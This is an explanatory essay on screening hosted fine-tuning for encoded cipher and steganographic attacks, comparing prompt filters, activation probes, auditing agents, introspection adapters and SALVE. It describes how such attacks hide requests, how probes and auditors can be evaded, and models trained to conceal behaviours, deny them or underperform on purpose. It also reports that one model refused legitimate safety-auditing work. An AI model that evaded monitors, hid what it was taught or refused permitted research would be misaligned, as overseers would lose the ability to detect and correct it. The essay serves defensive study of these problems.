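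*On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) proves a limit on prompt filters with a more elaborate version of the four replies about the table. A program that writes ordinary text uses random numbers to choose among likely next words. In the paper's construction, an attacker replaces these numbers with an encrypted request. The resulting prompt looks like any other, because good encryption looks random, but a specially built model can recover the numbers from the words and decrypt the request.

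To keep the filter from doing the same, the attacker locks the key inside a time-lock puzzle, which is quick to make and slow to solve. The solver starts with a number and squares it a fixed number of times, each time keeping only the remainder after division by another number, *n*. Every step needs the previous result, so adding computers doesn't speed it up. With a starting number of 2 and *n* = 33, ten squarings give

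2 → 4 → 16 → 25 → 31 → 4 → 16 → 25 → 31 → 4 → 16.

The puzzle's maker knows that 33 = 3 × 11 and can take a shortcut. Ten squarings raise 2 to the power 2¹⁰ = 1,024. Because (3 − 1) × (11 − 1) = 20, the maker can replace 1,024 with its remainder after division by 20, which is 4, and calculate 2⁴ = 16 directly. Real puzzles use numbers so large that nobody else can find the two factors.

A filter that has to run much faster than the model can't solve the puzzle in time. The theorem proves that there are models no such filter can protect, but not that GPT-4 or any other existing model is one of them. Ball and colleagues accept that the model they construct may behave in a contrived way. The theorem also doesn't cover a provider that uses its best model as the filter, because the filter would then not be much weaker than the model it protects.

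Ball and colleagues also prove versions that cover stronger filters. In one, the model and the attacker share a secret key that the filter doesn't have, similar to the way the customer and the tuned model share a code in an encoded fine-tuning attack. But the proof needs encryption that no realistic amount of computing can break, and the codes that models have learned so far are much weaker.

Ball and colleagues' theorem on output filters covers even filters more powerful than the model, but only where harm is hard to recognise. It assumes a measure of harm that neither the model nor the filter can consult, and the proof constructs that measure along with the model. They point out that a filter is easy to build where people can easily tell whether an output is harmful. In the fine-tuning experiments, people can easily tell that the forbidden answers are harmful once someone has decoded them.

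Ball and colleagues conclude from these results that no filter outside a model can make it safe, and that a defender needs access to the model's internals. The proofs support this conclusion about guaranteed safety, but they don't establish how often a good filter would stop the attacks people actually attempt, or whether access to the internals would be enough. A provider of hosted fine-tuning already has that access.

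## Do the model's internal activations give the meaning away?

To answer an encoded question, the tuned model has to work out its meaning. Suppose a customer of the provider that banned gardening advice sends an encoded question about pruning roses. The message may look like gibberish or a note about a storm, but the answer depends on facts about roses, so the subject must affect the model's calculations somewhere. The provider can inspect those calculations because they run on its own computers.

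A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. Each layer produces a list of numbers, called activations, for each token. Llama 3.1 70B, the model in the CIFR tests, has 80 layers, each producing 8,192 numbers per token. No person could read a meaning from these numbers, but a small classifier called an activation probe can learn which patterns go with which kind of request.

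A model that understands encoded text must represent its meaning in its activations, but perhaps not in a form that a small classifier, or probe, can extract. The provider also has no labelled harmful examples in a customer's private encoding, so it has to train the probe on other text. That helps only if the model represents "prune the roses" in much the same way in English and in the encoding.

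### A weighted sum and a threshold

The simplest kind is a linear probe. It multiplies each activation *h* by a weight *w*, adds the results and a constant *b*, and turns the total into a score between 0 and 1:

*z* = *w*₁*h*₁ + *w*₂*h*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*h*ₙ + *b*

score = 1 ÷ (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

The second line is the sigmoid function. It gives 0.5 when *z* is zero, approaches 1 as *z* grows and approaches 0 as *z* falls. The provider picks a threshold and flags any request that scores above it. It can also pick two thresholds, rejecting requests that score above the higher one and sending those between the two to a reviewer.

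Suppose a model had only three activations, and the gardening probe had weights of 2, −1 and 0.5 and a constant of −1. A question about roses that produced activations of 1.2, 0.3 and 0.8 would give

*z* = 2.4 − 0.3 + 0.4 − 1 = 1.5

and a score of 0.82. A question about oak tables with activations of 0.1, 0.9 and 0.4 would give *z* = −1.5 and a score of 0.18. With a threshold of 0.5, the provider would flag only the first.

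To train a probe, the provider collects activations from requests that it has already labelled harmful or harmless and adjusts the probe's weights until the scores match the labels as closely as possible. As *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) explains, high accuracy means that a probe can read a property from the activations. High accuracy doesn't show that the model uses that property, or that the probe has learned the property its makers had in mind.

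Probes also add very little computation, because the model computes its activations anyway. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, estimate that a probe reading every layer of Gemma 3 27B, an open model, needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. Even a small separate monitor model would need about 8 billion, roughly 21,000 times as many.

### One probe for many tuned models

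*Same Probe, Different Numbers* (2026) describes the usual practice as training a probe once for each model, task and level of numerical precision. This is awkward for hosted fine-tuning, where every customer has a different model and tuning changes the activations. *Towards Safeguarding LLM Fine-tuning APIs against Cipher Attacks* therefore tested whether a single probe could serve all the tuned models.

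They recorded activations at layer 32 for the last token of each request, when the model has processed the whole request. They trained one probe on activations from eight tuned versions of Llama 3.1 70B, four tuned on harmless data and four on encoded attacks. Most of the middle layers worked about as well as layer 32, and accuracy dropped only near the first and last layers.

The table compares the probe with two other monitors on the seven encoded attacks. One is Claude Sonnet, which read the text. The other is the tuned model itself, which the researchers warned to look for codes and then asked whether its own input was harmful.

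| Code | Did the probe train on it? | Probe | Claude Sonnet | Tuned model, asked |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Two letter tables | Yes | 100% | 100% | 99.7% and 99.8% |
| ASCII | Yes | 100% | 100% | 99.9% |
| Variant steganographic scheme | Yes | 100% | 45.8% | 87.4% |
| Third letter table | Only on other letter tables | 96.8% | 100% | 99.7% |
| Original steganographic scheme | Only on the variant | 99.3% | 80.7% | 88.5% |
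| Letter grid | No | 99.5% | 100% | 99.7% |

The probe did better than Claude Sonnet on steganography, but Sonnet did as well or slightly better on codes that look like gibberish. The fine-tuned model also did well when asked, but a provider can't rely on its answers, because the customer could have trained it to answer falsely.

The paper's headline figure of over 99% is an average across all seven codes, including the four the probe was trained on. The average for the three new codes is 98.5%. The probe did worst on the third letter table, although that code resembles its training codes more than the letter grid does. Each code had only one fine-tuned model, so the lower score may come from a quirk of that code's model.

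The probe was at least 99.6% accurate on the harmless fine-tunes, with 100% on the general-knowledge models and 99.9% on a protein dataset that it hadn't trained on. Like the accuracies for the text monitors, these figures combine false alarms and missed attacks. If all the errors on the set with the lowest accuracy were false alarms, the false positive rate would be at least 0.4%, and a customer who sent 10,000 harmless messages a month would have 40 or more wrongly flagged. The researchers describe the false positive rates as "low to moderate" and show that they depend on the threshold.

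### Harm or only code?

A probe trained only on plaintext detected little of the harm in unfamiliar codes. Adding a single family of codes to its training improved it sharply, and each further family helped less. The researchers conclude that the model represents harm independently of the code and that the probe learned this representation.

The training data allow other explanations. According to the paper's appendix, the harmful examples came from models tuned on a code and the harmless ones from models tuned on ordinary data, so the training data, like the test data, included no harmless encoded messages. The probe could have learned to detect harmful requests, encoded requests, or models that had been tuned on a code, since that tuning may itself change the activations. One family of codes would be enough to teach it either of the last two, which would also explain the sharp improvement.

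Some evidence suggests that the probe does more than detect encoded text. It let protein sequences through, so it doesn't flag all strange text, though its training included protein data labeled harmless. It also did well on the harmless customers' models, whose tests include harmful requests in plaintext. But the probe is a weighted sum, so some weights could respond to harm in plaintext and others to the presence of a code.

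*Trojan-Speak* offers better evidence that probes can pick up meaning. Its probe, trained on plaintext, detected harmful encoded messages only in the model that had learned the code. If the probe had merely reacted to odd-looking text, it should have flagged the same messages in a model that couldn't read them. It is unclear why training on plaintext worked better there than in CIFR, and *Trojan-Speak* does not establish how many false alarms such a probe would raise.

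Even in plain English, a probe can detect a cue that accompanies harm rather than harm itself. In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) trained probes on collections of harmful and harmless questions. The probes were more than 98% accurate on new questions from the same collections. On AdvBench, which was not used in training, a probe on Llama 3.1 70B flagged 16.7% of the harmful requests when trained on one collection and 0.4% when trained on another.

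To find out what the probes had learned, Wang and colleagues replaced the harmful part of each question with something harmless and left the rest alone, much as "How do I prune a rose?" might become "How do I paint a rose?". The probes still flagged most of the questions, and their accuracy fell from at least 98% to between 8% and 37%. When the researchers reworded the harmless questions, accuracy recovered to 83% or more. The probes had largely learned how people phrase harmful requests. They also reacted to alarming words, wrongly flagging 40–80% of harmless questions that contained them, such as one about killing (stopping) a Python process.

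A probe tested on CIFR could respond to the style of the harmful requests rather than their meaning if its training requests shared that style. All of CIFR's harmful test requests come from AdvBench, where most requests are blunt one-line orders. Encoding hides that style from a reader, but the model recovers it along with the meaning.

A probe that detects only the presence of a code would still help a provider stop encoded attacks. It would show that a model is decoding a hidden message, even in prose, where Claude Sonnet missed more than half of the attacks in one of the two schemes. But it might also block every question that contained a stock code, which would hurt customers like the furniture shop.

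### A hundred directions

The weights of a linear probe define a direction in activation space, and *z* measures how far a request's activations lie along it. Arditi and colleagues reported in 2024 that a single direction controls whether a model refuses. The CIFR researchers looked for a similar direction for harm and found many such directions.

After training the first probe, the researchers removed the direction it had used from the activations and trained another probe on what was left. They repeated this for 500 directions. They scored each probe by the chance that it ranks a random harmful request above a random harmless one, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The scores stayed close to perfect for about 100 directions and above chance until around 300.

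Suppose a model has two activations, and harmful requests produce (4, 4) while harmless ones produce (0, 0). Either number distinguishes them, so a probe might use only the first. If an attacker's training shifted the harmful requests to (0, 4), that probe would score them the same as harmless ones, although the second number would still distinguish them. The researchers warn of this risk. A provider could reduce it by running several probes on different directions, and at these prices it could afford hundreds.

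It is less certain that the directions represent harm. Encoded text differs from ordinary text in many ways besides its meaning, such as how it splits into tokens and how long it is. If the probes were detecting the encoding, each of the 100 directions could reflect some feature of it rather than harm.

The researchers tried to settle this by adding the directions to the model's activations while it answered. The model's answer to a harmless question about cybersecurity for small businesses barely changed, but it stopped refusing a request to explain hacking. However, in the examples they print, pushing strongly either forwards or backwards along the first direction weakened the refusal. Opposite pushes along a direction for "harmful" ought to have opposite effects, so the pushes may have just disrupted the model's ability to refuse. A comparison with pushes in random directions would help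 distinguish these explanations.

### Attackers who train the model that the probe reads

*AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) argues that monitors of internal signals can be harder to bypass than text filters because they depend on the model's understanding of its response. This argument is persuasive when attackers can only send prompts, because an attacker who hides the meaning of a request from the monitor risks hiding it from the model as well.

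Fine-tuning weakens the argument because it lets a customer change the model whose activations the probe reads, whereas they can't change a separate text monitor. Training might lead the model to represent the meaning in a way the probe doesn't detect. The CIFR probe held up across models tuned on very different data, so ordinary training seems to leave the relevant patterns mostly in place. However, none of the seven attacks tried to disturb those patterns, and the researchers list the lack of such adaptive attacks as a limitation. *Trojan-Speak* cites 2024 work by Bailey and colleagues in which disguised activations cut detection by this kind of monitor from 100% to 0%. This should be much harder for a customer of a hosted service, who can't see the activations or the probe's weights.

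The CIFR probe was also not trained on the attacks of Davies and colleagues, in which every sample is harmless on its own, and the researchers left testing it on those attacks to later work. The request in those attacks contains forbidden text in plain English, so a probe for harmful subjects would probably flag it, but it would probably also flag the moderator's abusive posts and the historian's leaflet.

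A probe might work better if it looked for signs that the model is working out the forbidden answer. The attacker's model has to do this before it can choose a phrasing, but a model that only translates a question doesn't need to. If models work out such answers anyway, as Davies and colleagues suspect, an honest customer's model would also have the answer in its activations, and the probe would find little difference between the two models.

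Existing probes do badly when harmful and harmless requests concern the same material. *The Entanglement Wall* (2026) tested this with 70 harmful requests and 70 harmless ones on matching topics. A probe on a Llama model, with a threshold set on broader data, blocked 69 of the 70 harmless requests.

The probes could score harmful requests higher than their harmless partners, but a single threshold has to work for every topic. Suppose a harmful question about roses scores 0.9 and its harmless partner 0.8, while a harmful question about ferns scores 0.6 and its partner 0.5. The harmful question scores higher in each pair, but any threshold low enough to catch the one about ferns also blocks the harmless one about roses.

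### Probes in service

Companies already use probes to guard models that customers haven't tuned. Cunningham and colleagues, who work at Anthropic, describe a system for Claude Sonnet 4.5 in which a linear probe reads every exchange while the model is answering. The probe passes exchanges above a threshold to a text classifier, about 5.5% of the total in a month-long trial that ended on 1 January 2026. The system then combines the two raw scores:

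*z* = 0.55 × *z* of the probe + 0.45 × *z* of the text classifier

The combination could help against encoded text. Suppose the text classifier can't decode the message and gives a *z* of −3, which alone would mean a 5% chance of harm. If the probe gives 4, the weighted sum is 2.2 − 1.35 = 0.85, or a score of 0.70. A high probe score can therefore outweigh a low one from the text classifier, although the outcome depends on Anthropic's threshold.

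In an earlier test on about 7,000 attempts to get information about weapons, a probe on Claude Sonnet 4 nearly matched a text classifier built from Haiku 4.5. The probe also made different mistakes. The scores of two text classifiers agreed more closely with each other than with the probe's, so combining a probe with a classifier worked best. Used alone, the probe flagged more harmless science questions than the classifiers did.

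During the trial on real traffic, the full system flagged 0.05% of requests. Testers spent about 1,700 hours attacking it and found one serious weakness in roughly 198,000 attempts. They attacked through prompts, so the result is little evidence of how the system would perform against a customer who can retrain the model that the probe monitors.

Google DeepMind has deployed probes in public versions of Gemini to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, found that simple probes could fail badly on unfamiliar kinds of input. A linear probe that averaged its scores over all tokens missed 13.7% of attacks in short prompts and 99.1% of those in very long ones.

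The average causes the failure. If 20 tokens in a prompt of 10,000 score 5 and the rest score −1, the average is

(20 × 5 − 9,980 × 1) ÷ 10,000 = −0.99

and the prompt looks harmless. The probe that Kramár and colleagues selected uses the highest-scoring stretch of text instead, and it missed only 3.0% of the long attacks. An encoded request hidden in a long file of ordinary text would pose the same problem. The CIFR probe, which reads only the last token, might handle such a file differently, but the benchmark doesn't test very long inputs.

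Kramár and colleagues also compared this probe with Gemini 2.5 Flash reading the text. The probe missed 2.4% of harmful requests whose wording had been altered with known tricks, and Gemini missed 8.7%. The probe missed 42.5% of harmful requests that another model had worked into a story, and Gemini missed 20.7%. Encoded messages are probably more like the requests with altered wording, because a code changes how a request is written but not what it asks for. In both companies' tests, a probe and a text monitor together did better than either alone.

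OpenAI uses probes as the first layer of monitoring for its own frontier training runs, evaluations and internal use of its coding tool Codex, according to BusinessToday's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. It is unclear whether any company runs probes on models that customers have fine-tuned. OpenAI's and Microsoft's descriptions of their fine-tuning checks don't mention activations.

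## Can an audit find out what a tuned model was taught?

A probe checks one request at a time, but a provider can also judge a fine-tuning job as a whole, because it has the customer's training file and the model from before and after tuning. Researchers have tried four ways of doing this on encoded attacks. The simplest is to ask the tuned model whether a piece of text is harmful. Another is to use an auditing agent, a separate model that reads the file and questions the tuned model. An introspection adapter is a small add-on that makes a tuned model describe what it has learned. SALVE, the newest method, searches for a written instruction that would have the same effect on a model as the training file.

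| Method | What the provider needs | When it can run |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Asking the tuned model | The tuned model | After tuning and during use |
| Auditing agent | The file, and the models before and after tuning | Before release |
| Introspection adapter | The tuned model's weights, and hundreds of practice models | Before release |
| SALVE | The file, and the weights of the model that the customer wants to tune | Before training on the file |

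### Asking the tuned model

Halawi and colleagues suggested using the tuned model as the monitor, because it can read the code. They gave the tuned GPT-4 its own encoded answers to the AdvBench requests and asked it whether the answers were harmful. It flagged 99.2% of them, while untuned GPT-4 flagged 4.2%.

Nearly all of those answers were harmful, so a judge that called everything harmful would have done just as well. A second test counts against that explanation. The tuned model judged encoded answers from a model trained only on the harmless first stage, and it agreed with untuned GPT-4's verdicts on the decoded answers 95% of the time. About three-quarters of the first-stage model's answers were refusals, so if the test covered all of them, calling everything harmful would have matched only about a quarter of the time.

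*Towards Safeguarding LLM Fine-tuning APIs against Cipher Attacks* asked its tuned models a similar question about incoming requests, and they scored between 87.4% and 99.9% on the seven codes. On the harmless customers' models, accuracy was at least 99.1% for six datasets and 86.0% for the seventh, the chat dataset on which Claude Sonnet also did worst. But the researchers had told the models to reject encoded messages, so a model, like the text monitors, could have scored well just by recognising a code.

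The attacker did not train the model to give false verdicts in either experiment. A customer could do so, because the provider's question is just another prompt to the model, and the customer's file shapes how the model answers prompts. A file that teaches a model to give gardening advice in code can also teach it to call that advice harmless. Halawi and colleagues raise the possibility that a file could teach the model to decline all requests to check text for safety. The provider could check the model's verdicts on readable gardening questions, but a model that judges plain English correctly may still give false verdicts on encoded text, just as it can refuse a request in plain English and comply with it in code.

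Researchers have already trained models to hide things in this way. *Introspection Adapters* uses AuditBench, a set of 56 models trained to have undesirable behaviours, such as quietly favouring one country's interests, and not to admit them when questioned. Without an adapter, two of the models never described their behaviour, even when testers tried to trick them into it.

An attacker can gain by training a model to deny falsely that its messages are harmful, but not by training it to claim falsely that they are. A provider can therefore treat an admission as evidence while giving a denial almost no weight. This makes the question worth asking, since asking takes little effort.

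### An agent that investigates the job

Egler and colleagues gave the investigation to a model that the customer has had no chance to train. Their auditing agent, published in October 2025, is Claude Sonnet 4 with instructions to examine a fine-tuning job and give it a risk score from 0 to 10. It can use six tools in any order, as often as it likes:

- reading individual rows of the training file
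- getting a summary of the whole file from a smaller model
- sending the same prompt to the original model and the tuned one
- running HEx-PHI, a list of harmful requests, on either model
- running HEx-PHI in an altered form, for example with every request in the customer's code
- writing and running short programs, for example to encode and decode text

The provider chooses a threshold and treats any job that scores at or above it as malicious.

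The altered safety test supplies what a standard test of a tuned model lacks. Suppose the provider that banned gardening advice audits a file with a row that pairs "water the plants" with "kqmvd mzv jcqxmb". That row gives away the code for ten letters, which is enough to write "When are the pears sweet?" as

> kzvx qdv mzv jvqdb bkvvm

The auditor sends this to both models. The original model replies that the text looks scrambled. The tuned model replies in code. The auditor decodes the reply, finds advice about pears and gives the job a high score.

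The transcripts Egler and colleagues published follow this pattern. In one, the auditor worked out the 2024 letter code from three rows of the file, wrote a harmful question in it and got a harmful answer from the tuned GPT-4.1. It also did this with the steganographic code, using a short program to decode the reply. That attack was harder to catch because the auditor had to track word order over longer passages. The files made the auditor's work easier because their first-stage rows describe the code and show encoded text beside plain text.

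### What the agent caught

The test included six other attacks. Two made the model comply when a conversation began with a particular instruction. A third hid a few harmful rows in an ordinary file. A fourth trained the model on insecure code, which can make it behave badly on unrelated subjects, and a fifth did the same but tied the bad behaviour to a trigger phrase. The sixth used lists of numbers from a badly behaved model, which can pass on that model's behaviour although the numbers look random. The test did not include the attack in which every sample is harmless and only the choice of phrasing carries the message.

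For comparison, Egler and colleagues tuned five models on harmless data: two general chat datasets, protein data, text in Kashmiri and insecure code written for teaching. For each set of tools, they ran 20 audits on each of the 13 models, which gave 160 audits of attack models and 100 of harmless ones. The table shows the share of attack audits that the agent flagged at three false positive rates.

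| Tools | No false alarms | 1% false positives | 5% false positives |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Standard safety test only | 0.6% | 19.4% | 29.4% |
| Reading the file only | 18.1% | 23.1% | 43.1% |
| Reading the file and questioning both models | 5.6% | 20.3% | 40.4% |
| The same, plus the altered safety test | 45.3% | 47.7% | 57.6% |
| All tools except running programs | 0% | 4.2% | 59.5% |
| All tools | 6.2% | 56.2% | 60.1% |

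The main result is the 56.2% in the last row, or 90 of the 160 audits. At that setting, the agent caught some attacks of every kind, including both encoded kinds. It did worst on the lists of numbers.

Detection rates at low false positive rates can depend on a single audit, because a 1% rate across 100 honest audits means one false alarm. With all the tools, one audit of an honest job scored at least 9. If the provider raised its threshold to let that job through, detection would fall from 56.2% to 6.2%. Removing the ability to run programs also seems to cut detection at the 1% rate, from 56.2% to 4.2%, but makes almost no difference at the 5% rate. A few honest jobs with top scores would explain this pattern better than the loss of a tool for encoding and decoding text.

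More tools also let the auditor find more faults in models tuned without malicious intent. The model tuned on Kashmiri sometimes failed to refuse harmful requests, though its answers were not very useful. The protein model got high scores because the auditor thought it was giving out false medical information. Egler and colleagues acknowledge that a strong enough auditor can make a harmless model misbehave. Some of these flags correctly identify an unsafe model even though the customer meant no harm. A provider that wants to withhold unsafe models would welcome such flags, while one trying to identify attackers would count them as mistakes.

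Repeating the audit helped more than adding tools. Egler and colleagues had the agent audit each job ten times, using only the file and questions to both models. They then gave the ten reports to an eleventh auditor that could investigate further. This method flagged 49.4% of attacks with no false alarms, compared with 5.6% for a single audit with the same tools.

Detection also depends on which model does the auditing. With the same two tools and a 1% false positive rate, OpenAI's o3 flagged 16.6% of attacks and Claude Sonnet 4 flagged 20.3%. Qwen 2.5 72B, an open model, was poor at drawing out the harmful behaviour. Egler and colleagues did not use Claude Opus 4, the stronger model in the same family as Sonnet 4, because its safeguards made it refuse to work with explicit cipher content.

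The researchers also ran the attack files through OpenAI's moderation classifier, which flagged nothing in most of them. The exceptions were two files built on HelpSteer, a public chat dataset. The classifier flagged 10.75% of HelpSteer's rows, including a harmless reflection on death, but none of the harmful rows hidden in one of the files. OpenAI's service accepted both jobs, so by 2025 it had probably stopped rejecting files over a single flagged row or was screening with a different classifier.

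All eight attacks predate the auditor, so none was designed to get past it. Egler and colleagues tried to distract the auditor and failed, but they expect a skilled attacker to do better, either with data that the auditor can't understand or with text in the file that manipulates it. Halawi and colleagues had similarly pointed out in 2024 that a customer's file could contain instructions aimed at any model that reads it.

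### Ten attackers among 10,000 jobs

The agent detects about half of all attacks and wrongly flags about 1% of honest jobs. Suppose, as in the earlier example of file screening, that ten of a provider's 10,000 jobs are malicious. The agent would catch about five of them and also flag about 100 of the 9,990 honest jobs, so only about one flagged job in 21 would come from an attacker.

The same result follows from multiplying the odds that a job is malicious by the ratio of the two rates:

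odds after a flag = (10 ÷ 9,990) × (50% ÷ 1%) ≈ 1 to 20

A flag multiplies the odds of an attack by 50, but the starting odds were only one to 999. If detection stayed at 50%, the false positive rate would have to fall to 0.05%, or one honest job in 2,000, for a flagged job to be as likely malicious as honest.

Demonstrating such a low rate takes far more testing than anyone has published. If a detector raises no false alarms in *n* audits of honest jobs, its true rate could still be as high as about 3 ÷ *n*, at the usual 95% level of confidence. To rule out a rate above 0.05%, a provider would need about

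3 ÷ 0.0005 = 6,000

clean audits, each on a different customer's job. Egler and colleagues ran 100, on five jobs. Their single false alarm is compatible with a true rate of about 5%, which would mean 500 flagged customers instead of 100. Their repeated audits raised no false alarms at all, and even that result allows a rate of up to about 3%.

Whether 100 false alarms are tolerable depends on what the provider does next. Automatic bans would ban 20 honest customers for each attacker. A small team could instead review the 105 jobs in a few days, while the customers wait a day or two. A second automatic audit would cut the 100 false alarms to one if its mistakes were independent of the first audit's, but it would probably flag the same protein file as the first.

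The five attackers the agent missed are also a problem. A detector that catches half of all attempts lets through three-quarters of the attackers who try twice, unless the provider links the two attempts.

Cost is not a serious obstacle for large jobs. An audit that used only the file and questions to both models took several minutes and cost about $1, less than 1% of the average cost of the tuning jobs in the experiment. The longer audit that produced the 56.2% result used more tools and costs more, but Egler and colleagues don't say how much. Ten audits and a review would cost at least $10. For the smallest jobs, such as the ten-example attack on GPT-3.5 Turbo, the audit would cost more than the training.

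### Making a tuned model describe itself

*Introspection Adapters*, from April 2026, goes back to questioning the tuned model, but the provider first attaches an adapter, a small set of extra weights that can change the model's behaviour while attached. Because the provider does this after the customer's training has ended, that training is no longer the final influence on how the model answers questions about itself.

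The researchers made about 600 copies of Llama 3.3 70B, each trained to have a known habit. For example, one copy brought up tidal pools in any conversation, and another added mistakes when asked to correct spelling. They then trained a single adapter across these copies so that each copy, with the adapter attached, would state its own habit when asked a general question, such as whether it had any unusual characteristics. A final round of training favoured accurate descriptions over invented ones.

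An adapter that had only memorised those habits would be useless to a provider, which doesn't know what a customer has taught a model. The researchers therefore tested it on models with habits that weren't in its training data. On AuditBench it got a correct description at least once from 50 of the 56 models that resisted questioning. An investigating agent equipped with the adapter identified the hidden behaviour 59% of the time, compared with 53% for the next best tool. This is good evidence that training a model not to reveal something doesn't remove the information. But AuditBench trained its models to withstand ordinary questions, and an attacker who knew about adapters might train a model to withstand adapters instead.

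For the encoded attack, the researchers built nine models, each with a different code. Nothing in the adapter's training involved encoded text or the removal of refusals. They attached the adapter to each model and asked a fixed set of questions, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 condensed the answers into five guesses about what the model had learned. They ran this procedure five times per model and counted a run as a success if any of the five guesses was right.

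The method succeeded in 26 of 45 runs (57.8%), and at least once on seven of the nine models. Individual answers were right only 7% to 28% of the time, depending on the model, so much of the method's success came from the summary.

The correct guesses described the attack's effect, compliance with harmful requests, but never mentioned a code. The researchers attribute this to the code's name appearing only on the user's side of the training examples, while fine-tuning teaches a model to produce its own side. The omission matters little to a provider, because compliance is what it needs to know about. But the guess would not help the provider decode the file, and the provider could not easily confirm it, because the model would still refuse harmful requests in plain English.

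The adapter's main weakness is false alarms. It tends to describe habits from its training even when the model it is attached to lacks them, and the researchers list its high false positive rate as a limitation. In another test, they looked for models that underperform on purpose. With the adapter attached, 33.0% of answers from two models that did this included a claim of deliberate underperformance, as did 15.8% of answers from comparable models that did not. The researchers note that they had no benign tuned versions of the 70B model to use as a control in this test.

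The 57.8% therefore can't be used in the calculation with 10,000 jobs, because nobody has measured how often an honest customer's model would produce "complies with harmful requests" among its five guesses. Allowing five guesses makes a false match more likely than allowing one. If one honest model in ten produced that phrase, the provider would have about 1,000 false alarms.

The method takes a lot of work to set up, because a provider has to build hundreds of practice models for each base model it offers. The provider can then attach the same adapter to every customer's version with little extra work. The method also seems to work better on larger models. With an adapter, a Qwen3 model with 0.6 billion weights correctly described 37.7% of new habits of the kinds covered in the adapter's training, and one with 14 billion weights described 77.3%. Without an adapter, neither reached 10%. On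 the larger model, a tiny adapter attached to a single layer performed about two-thirds as well as the full adapter. The researchers take this as a sign that the model already contains the information and needs only slight help to express it.

### Finding an instruction that matches the file

*Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (September 2026) introduced SALVE, which starts from the training file instead of the finished model. Fine-tuning on a file makes its answers more probable. A written instruction can do the same without any training, so the instruction that raises the answers' probability most may describe what the file teaches.

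Suppose many of the answers in the furniture shop's file are "Yes, it does." The untuned model might give that reply a probability of 1/16. With the instruction "Answer in one sentence" the probability might rise to 1/4, and with "Answer in three words" to 1/2. SALVE scores each instruction by the negative logarithm of the probability, averaged over the file, where lower is better:

−log₂(1/16) = 4, −log₂(1/4) = 2, −log₂(1/2) = 1

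"Answer in three words" wins, and anyone reading it learns something true about the file.

In theory, this should work when a model wrote all the answers in a file while following a single hidden instruction. The average score for any candidate instruction is then the sum of two parts. One is the randomness of the answers, which is the same for every candidate. The other measures how much the candidate's answers differ from the hidden instruction's, and it can't fall below zero. Given enough data, the hidden instruction therefore gets the lowest score. The answers in an encoded attack don't come from a single hidden instruction, so the theory is a reason to try the method on them but doesn't show that it will work.

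Nobody can score every possible instruction, so the search first puts a block of adjustable numbers where the instruction would go and tunes them to make the file's answers as probable as possible. People can't read these numbers, so SALVE then asks the model to repeat its instructions, which often makes it put the numbers into words. Because these replies are unreliable, the search builds the text one sentence at a time. In each of 12 rounds, it tries up to 64 continuations, scores them on 256 examples from the file and keeps the best four.

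The researchers developed SALVE for data with a hidden message that no single row shows. They told a model to love a particular animal and had it write lists of numbers. Training on these lists can give another model the same preference. From the numbers alone, SALVE recovered an instruction that named the animal in 18 of 20 attempts. The closest earlier method did so in 7, and the seven other methods in the comparison did so in none. When the researchers mixed in unrelated numbers, SALVE kept naming the animal for roughly as long as the data still changed the behaviour of a model trained on it.

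They then tried it on encoded attacks against Qwen2.5 14B and Gemma 4 31B, using four codes on each. They started from the model after the harmless first stage, because it could already read the code. They then searched for an instruction that matched the encoded harmful data of the second stage. They ran four searches for each combination of model and code, and another model sorted the recovered texts into explicit harmful instructions, references to harmful topics, and generic text.

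In all eight combinations, at least one of the four searches produced an explicit harmful instruction or a reference to a harmful topic. Several of the texts recovered on Qwen were instructions to ignore ethics and help with crimes, while many of those recovered on Gemma were instructions to refuse harmful requests. For the provider that banned gardening advice, the first kind would be like recovering "Explain how to grow anything the user asks about" and the second like recovering "Never discuss gardening", and either would reveal the subject of the file. The researchers suspect that Gemma's safety training affects how it puts the numbers into words.

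The same searches produced generic text in all but one case when run on the control models, which had not learned the codes. The encoded rows looked equally strange in both arms, so strangeness can't explain the difference. The search finds the harm because the model can decode the rows. CIFR left open whether strangeness explains the results for text monitors.

SALVE also gives the customer less opportunity to plant false answers. The model that puts the numbers into words has already trained on the customer's first-stage data, so its wording might mislead. But the search keeps a sentence only if it makes the file's answers more probable, however the model describes itself. A customer might still stop the model from proposing the revealing sentences, but nobody has tested whether that works.

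A provider would have to solve some practical problems before relying on SALVE. In the experiment, SALVE received only the harmful second-stage data. That data is already separate if the customer tunes the model in two successive jobs, but otherwise the provider has to find the relevant rows. One instruction can also express much less than a full round of fine-tuning, so the search may capture only a file's most obvious effect. And because the result was "at least one search in four", a provider would have to run several searches per job and act even if only one was alarming.

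The control also leaves open how SALVE would treat honest customers, because the control used the attackers' own data. The scheme that sorted the recovered texts counts an instruction to refuse harmful requests as a reference to harmful topics, and a company that tunes a model to moderate abusive posts might well produce such an instruction. The furniture shop should do better, because a search on its stock codes with a model that had learned to read them ought to recover something like "Describe the item of furniture". The provider could then approve the job without asking for the catalogue. The researchers did not test a harmless file written in code.
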